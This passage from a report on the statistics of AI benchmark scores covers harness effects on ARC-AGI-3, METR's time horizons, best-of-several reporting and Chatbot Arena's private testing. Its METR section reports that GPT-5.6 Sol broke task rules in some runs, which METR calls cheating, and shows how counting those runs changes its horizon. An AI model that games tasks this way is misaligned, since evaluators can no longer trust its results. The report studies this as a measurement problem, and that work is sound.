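| 10,000 | ±0.9 points | ±6.9 points | 20% |

As the benchmark grows, the items-only interval narrows around Heron's score under one harness, and that score may be some way from the average. Messing found the same pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. With 2,000 comparisons, nominal 95 per cent intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over three judges and five prompts only 78 per cent of the time.

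The items-only interval is still correct for a claim about one set-up, but it is too narrow for the claim that Heron "does 70 per cent of office tasks", since most users will have a different harness.

Testing every model under the same harness removes any effect they all share, but the harness can still suit one model better than another. The published intervals on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard cover only reruns of the same tasks, and they separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's intervals also allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, and they separated none. When Berriche and colleagues reran their ten models under one standardised set-up, nine moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

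To narrow the wider interval, an evaluator has to average over more set-ups, and a small pilot can show which part of the evaluation to vary. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, most of the variation came from the choice of judge and its interactions with other factors. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost. On MMLU, about 80 per cent of the variance came from the questions, so the budget was better spent on adding questions.

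The formula treats prompts and harnesses as random draws from a larger population. But developers choose theirs for a reason, and six harnesses are a small sample for estimating a variance. The 3.5 points are therefore a rough guide to other harnesses, and may be far too low for some.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that Astra's best score on the secret puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

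| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness's effect on the score ranges from about 36 points at maximum reasoning effort to 80 at low effort. Effort hardly changes the score under the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be chance.

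ARC Prize compares models by their Standard scores, and argues that a truly general AI should solve the games even with such a minimal harness. It originally kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built the harness. The technology site The Decoder reports that, with a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness was built for and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

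This example is weak evidence against the Provider Adapter, which manages memory and contains no strategies for particular games. OpenAI argues that its models learn in training to build on their earlier reasoning, and that its products let them do so. The harness it examined in July 2026 deleted the reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. A harness that treats all models alike can therefore still put some at a disadvantage. TNW also points out that any customer can use the adapter's features, and Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost less than its 62.7 per cent run ($18,817 against $26,098).

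Both figures can reasonably count as Astra's score, but for different purposes. The 62.7 per cent is the figure to compare with Sol's 7.8 per cent under the Standard harness. The 99.9 per cent shows what Astra can do with features its users have, and a safety evaluator who relied on the lower figure would badly underestimate Astra. But the 99.9 per cent is weak evidence that Astra is better than its rivals, because they may also do far better with other harnesses. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

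### Ways of stating the spread

The simplest way to report a spread is to give the lowest and highest scores. This is easy to understand, but the range widens with more attempts, as the bands in AISI's charts do. If scores follow a bell curve with LiveMCPBench's standard deviation of 5.4 points, five runs will span about 13 points on average and 100 runs about 27. Adding set-ups also widens the range, so more thorough evaluators will report wider ranges. A single broken set-up can also determine one end of the range, as with GPT-5.4's 0.3 per cent on SecEval.

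A percentile range, such as the 10th to the 90th, reduces the influence of extreme scores. But it requires many set-ups, and it depends on what the evaluator counts as a separate set-up. If eight of ten set-ups are rewordings of one prompt under the same harness, the range will mostly reflect the effect of rewording.

Variance components, as in Messing's formula, show which stage causes the variation and how much adding prompts or graders would reduce it. They suit researchers designing a benchmark but are harder for other readers to interpret. A single figure for the harness would also hide how much its effect on Astra depended on reasoning effort.

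ARC Prize now reports a score from one standard set-up alongside a score from one that uses the provider's own features. Epoch AI similarly distinguishes between a standard harness, for comparing models, and the leading commercial products, for measuring the limits of what models can do. This takes only two set-ups, and it is clear what each score measures. But the higher score is only the best that anyone has found so far, so it depends on how hard they looked. This pair is probably the most useful of the four for a headline, provided the evaluator also lists the other set-ups and their scores.

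### Who decides which set-ups are reasonable

*You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* says benchmark papers should describe the whole set-up, test the main choices in it and, ideally, replace the single score with a range over reasonable set-ups. But whoever decides which set-ups are reasonable can shape the range. A developer could include only harnesses that give its model high scores, or fill a dangerous-capability test with weak ones to make the model look safer.

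Messing's MMLU experiment shows how much one such decision can matter. A fifth prompt did not tell models to answer with a letter, and many replies reached the length limit before giving one. Messing excluded it under the rule that all prompts must ask for the same answer format. If Messing had kept it and marked those replies wrong, the share of the variance due to prompts would have risen from 2.7 to 70 per cent. The rule is sensible, but another evaluator might argue that real users often forget to specify a format.

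Some set-ups are easy to rule out, such as a harness that cuts a model off before it can answer. But Berriche and colleagues concede that there are several defensible ways to extract answers, award partial credit and handle unreadable replies, and they had to choose one way of doing each for their standardised set-up. Opinions about which set-ups are acceptable also change. A range over the set-ups that ARC Prize allowed on its official leaderboard at launch would have excluded the Provider Adapter, and therefore Astra's score of 99.9 per cent.

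The same objection applies to a single score, because a developer who publishes one figure has also decided which set-up is reasonable, and readers cannot see which others it considered. A range at least shows part of that decision. It is not a confidence interval, because it is not guaranteed to contain the score a user would get in any fixed share of cases, such as 95 per cent.

Evaluators can make scores harder to manipulate. Yorke recommends choosing a few plausible alternative set-ups in advance and running each one twice, since some are much less repeatable than others. Someone other than the developer could choose them. Publishing every set-up in full with its score would let readers disregard any they consider unreasonable. At present they often can't, because the documentation is incomplete. Working from the documentation alone, Berriche and colleagues could not reproduce 44 of the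 72 settings they checked.

Most lists will be short because runs are expensive. At ARC Prize's listed prices, the twelve Astra runs cost about $359,000 in total. Re-marking answers is far cheaper because the model doesn't have to run again. Hasan and Lwowski therefore make the more modest request that benchmarks report scores under at least two marking rules, and the share of replies that did not follow the required format.

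## METR's time horizon as a range of task lengths

When tasks can be put in order, an evaluator can measure where the range that a model can handle ends. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, orders tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself usually needs much less time.

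### From passes and failures to a length

METR first assigns each task a length. It times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security as they do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. (For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.) If there is no reliable human time, METR uses an estimate. The original suite had 170 tasks. The shortest, such as recognising which of four files is a shell script, took a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies took eight hours.

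The model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. For tasks with partial scores, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. METR chooses the harness using a small group of tasks and runs the main test on a separate, larger group.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100 per cent for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. For a task that takes people a time t, it gives:

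Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitting program finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. β determines how steeply the curve falls. Only the ratio t/h matters, so going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten to twenty. That is why METR plots success against the logarithm of task length. The 80 per cent horizon, the length at which the same curve crosses 80 per cent, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

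Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, tries eight tasks of each of seven lengths, once each:

| Task length | Solved | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 of 8 | 96% |
| 30 minutes | 7 of 8 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 5 of 8 | 74% |
| 2 hours | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 3 of 8 | 26% |
| 8 hours | 1 of 8 | 11% |
| 16 hours | 0 of 8 | 4% |

The best fit has an h of 2 hours and a β of about 1.48, so Heron's 80 per cent horizon is 120 × (1/4)^(1/1.48), or 47 minutes.

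A developer who drew a boundary by hand around the solved tasks could claim that Heron "handles tasks of up to eight hours". But Heron failed 20 of the 48 tasks inside that boundary, which reaches eight hours only because of one success. If Heron had failed that task too, the boundary would drop to four hours, while the fitted horizon would only fall to about 1 hour 50 minutes. The hand-drawn boundary also tends to move outwards as the developer tries more long tasks, because each one is another chance of a lucky success. The fitted curve reflects failures as well as successes, although a developer could still distort it by dropping tasks after seeing the results.

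Even a fitted horizon doesn't sharply separate the tasks a model can do from those it can't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the results, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The interval around a horizon

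METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which simulates repeating the test with other tasks. The suite groups similar tasks into about 80 families. METR draws families at random, with some coming up more than once and others not at all, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task, and refits the curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times to calculate an interval for the growth trend. Drawing families first accounts for the similarity between related tasks, as a clustered standard error does. METR also gives tasks in larger families less weight, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four single-task families.

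These intervals are wide. In a January 2026 note, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs tasks a model fails in order to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

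METR is more confident about the trend in time horizons than about any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the horizons together. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with an uncertainty interval of 166 to 240 days.

### Choices that move the boundary

The bootstrap accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but it assumes that any replacements would come from the same source. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. According to METR's announcement of the new version (2026), GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, from 138 to 214 minutes, while an early GPT-4's fell by 57 per cent, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR thought the new tasks probably differed somewhat in difficulty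 from the old ones, and attributed this to updating the suite without rigid selection criteria.

Long tasks are still scarce. The enlarged suite of 228 tasks has 31 of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. Only five tasks in the suite run 16 hours or longer, and METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A few tasks can therefore change a horizon substantially. In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

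METR also reported in the March post that it had just fixed an error in its fitting program. A penalty on large values of β had made every curve slightly too shallow. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a curve that is too shallow falls slowly from the high success rates on those tasks and reaches 50 per cent at too long a task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

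The corrected curve can still give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and without them it could fall more steeply and cross 50 per cent at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raised their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. These results mostly stayed within the published intervals.

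*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates from the data how task difficulty rises with length. In METR's results for 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper's curves were better at predicting results left out of the fitting than a logistic curve with one slope for all models, which was in turn better than METR's usual method.

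Errors in the human times add further uncertainty that the published intervals leave out. METR calculated that 80 per cent of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of estimates within a factor of four. The lengths given for the tasks listed as longest are probably too high on average, because a task is more likely to be listed among the longest if its length is overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60 per cent.

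The choice of success level changes the horizon even more. Kwa and colleagues found 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones. For Opus 4.6 the gap was about tenfold, roughly 70 minutes against 12 hours. Both figures come from one curve with two parameters, so they are not independent measurements. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. According to its January note, measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1 per cent of them faulty.

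### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had broken the rules of the task in some of its runs. METR calls this cheating, and on its own harness it had detected a higher rate for Sol than for any other public model. The horizon depended mostly on how these runs were counted:

| Treatment of runs that broke the rules | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
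|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The other two estimates fall outside the interval for the standard rule because the bootstrap resamples tasks and attempts but keeps the scoring rule fixed.

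Each rule has a drawback. Counting the runs as failures could understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks properly. Counting them as successes credits it for work it did not do in the required way. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

METR put all three estimates in the summary of its report and said it considered none of them robust measurements. The result depended too heavily on which rule-breaking runs METR detected and how it treated them, and the highest estimate was far beyond the range its task suite can measure. METR also thought the wording of its prompts and task instructions could affect how often a model breaks the rules. It concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI supplied for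 other benchmarks.

This disclosure is a good safeguard against selective reporting. METR already had a standard rule, so 11.3 hours was the default whatever the other rules gave, and readers can see how much the estimate depends on that rule. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result.

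METR has more discretion over which models get a horizon. Its policy is to publish a horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it "can stand behind", and it tells readers not to treat the tracker as a complete record. In August 2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without horizons. METR cites limited capacity, and its checks take time because several people review each run flagged as a possible breach of the rules. But when a horizon is missing, outsiders cannot tell whether METR had no time to measure the model or did not trust the result.

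### Criticisms and METR's replies

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objects that a graph based on 50 per cent success does not address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems. METR largely agrees in its January note, warning that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate every shorter task, because some work is only worth automating at success rates of 98 per cent or more. In its defence, METR points out that the 80 per cent horizon has grown at nearly the same rate as the 50 per cent one. This supports the trend but does little to show which tasks people can safely delegate today.

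Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers. METR had acknowledged the first problem from the start. Its tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, though they improved on those at a similar rate. On the sample, METR replies that it made reasonable judgement calls and applied them consistently. The January note concedes that top engineers would be faster than the people METR timed. It adds that the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length would not change the doubling time much. But it also reports a colleague's warning that if METR has systematically misjudged the length of the long tasks, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

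A more recent criticism uses data from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from such data that models reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He finds that the horizons projected from METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

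Part of this gap comes from whose time is measured. METR says on its tracker that its two-hour tasks are what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and that someone who knows the project would be faster. In a small test on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. That difference is probably too small to explain the whole gap, which is 33 times or more. But Naam's comparison also depends on his adjustments to OpenAI's figures and on a rule of thumb for converting a general capability index into a horizon. His evidence is a good reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to everyday research, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

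METR released a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also includes work that calls for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months. Astra's figure of about a week and Sol's 11.3 hours come from different suites, so the difference may partly reflect the change of tasks.

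## Reporting the best of several runs, versions or benchmarks

METR published all three of its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, but most announcements give a single figure per benchmark. If that figure is the best of several runs, we can use basic probability to estimate how much too high it is on average.

### The expected maximum

Suppose Heron's developer runs it on DeskBench ten times with the same set-up and reports only the best score. Heron's long-run score is 66 per cent, and single runs vary around that by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, each run has a 93.3 per cent chance of landing less than 3 points above the mean. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about one half, so in about half of such batches the best run is at least 3 points too high. On average, the best of ten runs is 1.54 standard deviations,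 or 3.1 points, above the mean, so the developer would typically report about 69 per cent.

| Runs | Average excess of the best run | Excess if the deviation is 2 points | Ordinary 95% intervals that contain the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.56 deviations | 1.1 points | 95% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 88% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 78% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 | 60% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 28% |

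The last column is for benchmark accuracy, where variation between runs is the only source of error. The ordinary interval around one run is plus or minus 3.9 points, and its calculation assumes that the run is as likely to be too low as too high. The best of ten runs is too low only if all ten fall below the true mean, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. With the best of two runs, the interval still contains the true mean 95 per cent of the time, but nearly all the misses are overestimates. An interval for generalized accuracy is wider, so it misses less often, but selection shifts it upwards by the same amount.

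Readers can correct for this only if they know the number of runs, because a score of 70 per cent could be the only run or the best of fifty. The best of ten runs lies between 0.5 and 2.8 standard deviations above the mean in 95 per cent of cases. So if the developer announces 70 per cent as the best of ten, Heron's true score is probably between 64.4 and 69.0, all below the announced score. Without the correction, the interval would be 66.1 to 73.9. Averaging all ten runs would be better still, because the interval around the average is only plus or minus 1.2 points.

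All this assumes that the runs are equally good. If they used different prompts or different versions of the model, the run with the highest score may really be better, and subtracting 3 points would be too much. The simplest remedy is a final test on fresh items, which NAAIMES recommends for elicitation. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) develop a version for prompt searches that makes fuller use of the items. They freeze a shortlist of prompts and split a separate pool of items many times, each time using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score the result. In tests with eleven open models, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default.

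Repeated selection can make the error large. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines loops in which a language model repeatedly proposes new versions of a system and an automatic rule decides which to keep. After 19 generations, the gain on the items used for selection exceeded the gain on unseen items by an average of 10.8 points with 16 selection items and 1.8 points with 256.

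Leaderboards exaggerate the winner's score even if every entrant submits only one run, because ranking by score favours lucky entrants. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the effect by drawing random subsets of a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models again on each subset, and measuring how much higher each subset's winner scores there than on the full benchmark. They then scale the excess to the size of the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 tasks, two systems shared the lead at 79.2 per cent, which the correction lowers to 78.3. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, they ranked models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction cut the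 average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

### Declared best-of-k and majority votes

Some scoring methods use several attempts by design. In best-of-k scoring, the model passes an item if any of its k attempts succeeds. In majority voting, the model answers each item several times and its most common answer counts. If Heron gets a question right 60 per cent of the time, it has a 94 per cent chance of getting it right at least once in three attempts, and a 65 per cent chance of getting it right at least twice.

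Both methods apply a fixed rule to every item, so a user can repeat them with k times the compute. Best-of-k suits work that is easy to check, such as code that comes with tests, while voting doesn't need a checker. When a developer reports the best of three whole runs, users have no rule they can follow to reproduce the score, because it depends on a lucky run.

Even when a developer states how it chose a score, readers can be misled if they miss the explanation. A table that compares one model's best of four attempts with another's single attempt makes the first model look better than it is. A developer that used majority voting without saying so would report a score that ordinary users would not get.

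### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength θ and estimates the chance that model i beats model j as θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ). A model with a 100-point lead over another on the site's scale wins about 64 per cent of the votes between them.

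*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let some developers test unreleased versions of their models under code names and then publish only the score of the version they released. The team, made up of academics and staff of the AI developer Cohere, identified these versions by asking them who had made them. They counted 27 from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories tested between January and March 2025. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

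Their statistical objection is that Bradley-Terry ratings require an unbiased sample of votes for each model. If a developer submits a version regardless of its score, lucky and unlucky votes cancel out on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of N versions favors those with lucky votes, so the expected score is higher than that of any version picked in advance.

To estimate the size of the effect, the team drew one score per version at random from a bell curve centred on 1200 and recorded the highest, repeating this 100 times for each number of versions. The best of ten was about 100 points above the average. An appendix reports a gain of 50 points for 20 versions. By the arithmetic above, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions, and the second about 27. The team assumed these spreads and had no data on how much the private versions differed.

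"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a small experiment on the live Chatbot Arena site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operators objected that the simulation's result came entirely from its arbitrary spread, and that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, one of them plus or minus 27 points. The second objection is correct, since a 17-point gap between identical copies is ordinary noise, but it doesn't answer the criticism that a developer who keeps the higher score benefits from that noise.

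Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree less than it seems about how much luck can add to a score. For picking the best of 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points, using an approximation that is somewhat too high for so few versions. The exact figure under their assumptions is about 14 points, and LMArena's simulation gave about 11. The gain from luck also shrinks as new votes come in after release.

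Most of the disagreement is about versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain from picking the best one as bias. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators' side, answers that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. In an example from the paper, the true scores of 50 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best performer would score about 47 points above the average version, and only about 4 of those points would be luck. The rest would be a real advantage, at least with Arena's voters.

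The operators' defence works if the developer releases the version that won and its rivals have the same opportunity. LMArena says that its rules for pre-release testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. The finding that academic laboratories submitted none is compatible with this, since they may not have known they could. A version may also win votes on the site without being better elsewhere. When the Cohere team trained a small model on a mixture with 70 per cent Arena data, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, while its MMLU score fell from 66.5 to 65.9. The operators dismiss this experiment because the test has a fixed set of 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the gain, but the gain still did not carry over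 to MMLU.

The operators changed some rules afterwards. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) published in September, a model tested before release keeps a "preliminary" score until it has received enough fresh votes, and a public list shows which models have been retired from voting. The site is now called Arena. Under the April 2026 version of its policy (Arena, 2026), developers whose models get a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model if it turns out to differ.

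Fresh votes are a good way to correct for luck, because they play no part in the selection. But Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every tested version's score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time, and the current rules include neither. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. Readers of the leaderboard therefore don't know how many versions a developer tried.

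### Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and one of them, Maverick, immediately ranked second on Chatbot Arena. Users were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the leaderboard version differed slightly from the public one and was "optimized for conversationality".

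In a statement on 8 April, quoted by Willison (2025), the operators identified the submitted model as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and added the released version to the site, where it ranked 32nd.

Readers mistook the experimental version's rank for that of a model they could download. New votes could not have corrected the score, because the experimental version really was better at winning votes.

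In January 2026 the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that Meta's staff had raised the scores by using different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to found his own company, and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes an interview full of complaints about Meta, so he was not a neutral source. Still, his account fits what the operators had found on their own site.

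Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI group, denied at the time that the company had trained the models on test sets. Training on test sets would have been contamination, which is a separate issue from choosing a different version for each test.

Such choices can mislead customers. Suppose one version of Heron scores 70 per cent on office work and 60 on programming, and another scores 62 and 68. A table that lists the higher score for each task, 70 and 68, contains only genuine results but describes a model that no customer can get. It implies an average of 69, when both versions average 65.

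### Benchmarks missing from launch tables

A developer can also run many benchmarks and publish only those on which its model does well. If Heron is exactly as good as a rival on 20 benchmarks, it will score higher on about ten of them by chance, and a table of only those ten would show Heron ahead on every benchmark listed.

Developers often have innocent reasons for omitting a benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores for MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500. Several leading models already score above 90 per cent on MMLU, so it no longer separates them well. The paper adds that developers may also drop a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons, and that readers cannot tell from a gap in the table which reason applies.

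Outsiders can compare a launch table with the one for the developer's previous model and ask about any benchmark that has disappeared. They can also look at what other developers report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an audit of benchmark quality, collected the headline tables of five release reports, including those for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and kept only benchmarks that appeared in at least two. One developer can't easily skew such a list in its own favour, but the list would still miss a benchmark that every developer left out because its models scored poorly.

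Independent results eventually fill some of the gaps. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that they arrive weeks to months after a release, when many readers have already formed their opinion from the launch table.

### Epoch AI's check of self-reported scores

If developers routinely published lucky runs, independent repetitions should come out lower. Epoch AI compared published GPQA-Diamond scores with its own measurements for eight models, one from each of eight developers:

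| Model | Published | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their scores with undeclared majority voting. Even Maverick's published score is compatible with the independent one, whatever Meta did on other benchmarks.

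The comparison is good evidence against gross inflation, but it could easily miss the kind of selection described above. Epoch AI's standard errors are between 2 and 3.2 points, so a published score would have to be about 4 to 6 points too high to be distinguishable from noise. Reporting the best of ten runs with a standard deviation of 2 points would add only about 3. Excluding the Mistral figure, which came from a third party, six of the seven published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven are 1.1 points higher on average. If published scores were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, six or more of seven would be higher about one time in 16, so this is at most weak evidence of mild selection.

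GPQA-Diamond also favours honest reporting, because anyone can rerun it cheaply. Developers can report selectively more easily on long tasks with tools, where reruns are expensive and outsiders may not have the same harness.

### When a low score is welcome

For dangerous capabilities, developers can instead have an incentive to report low scores. This incentive grows as regulators tie extra scrutiny to capability thresholds, a practice that *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes as increasingly common. The worst of ten equally good runs averages 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, just as the best averages 1.54 above it.

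Weak elicitation can lower a score much more than an unlucky run can. If scores on a test of cyber attacks varied as much between set-ups as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3, the choice of set-up could decide whether a model crosses a threshold. A developer can, to its benefit, stop improving the prompts and tools once the model has scored safely low, and still report every run it made.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) acknowledges that current tests may significantly underestimate what models can do, because somebody may later find a better prompt or harness. It recommends treating the results as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin. It also recommends that developers publish results from before they add safeguards, since a model that refuses dangerous requests will score low regardless of its capabilities. The argument is based on incentives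 and the limits of testing, and does not require assuming that any developer has deliberately aimed for low scores.

In these tests, reporting the highest score is usually the more honest choice. Attackers can keep trying, so the best result an evaluator finds is closer to the real risk than the average. Luck may still inflate that result, but an overestimate leads to unnecessary precautions rather than the missing ones an underestimate may cause. A lower bound on a model's capabilities can show that it is dangerous, but a developer needs an upper bound to argue that it is safe. Readers can only judge how close the reported maximum is to that upper bound if they know how many set-ups the evaluator tried and how much effort went into them.

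## Choosing the tasks after seeing the results

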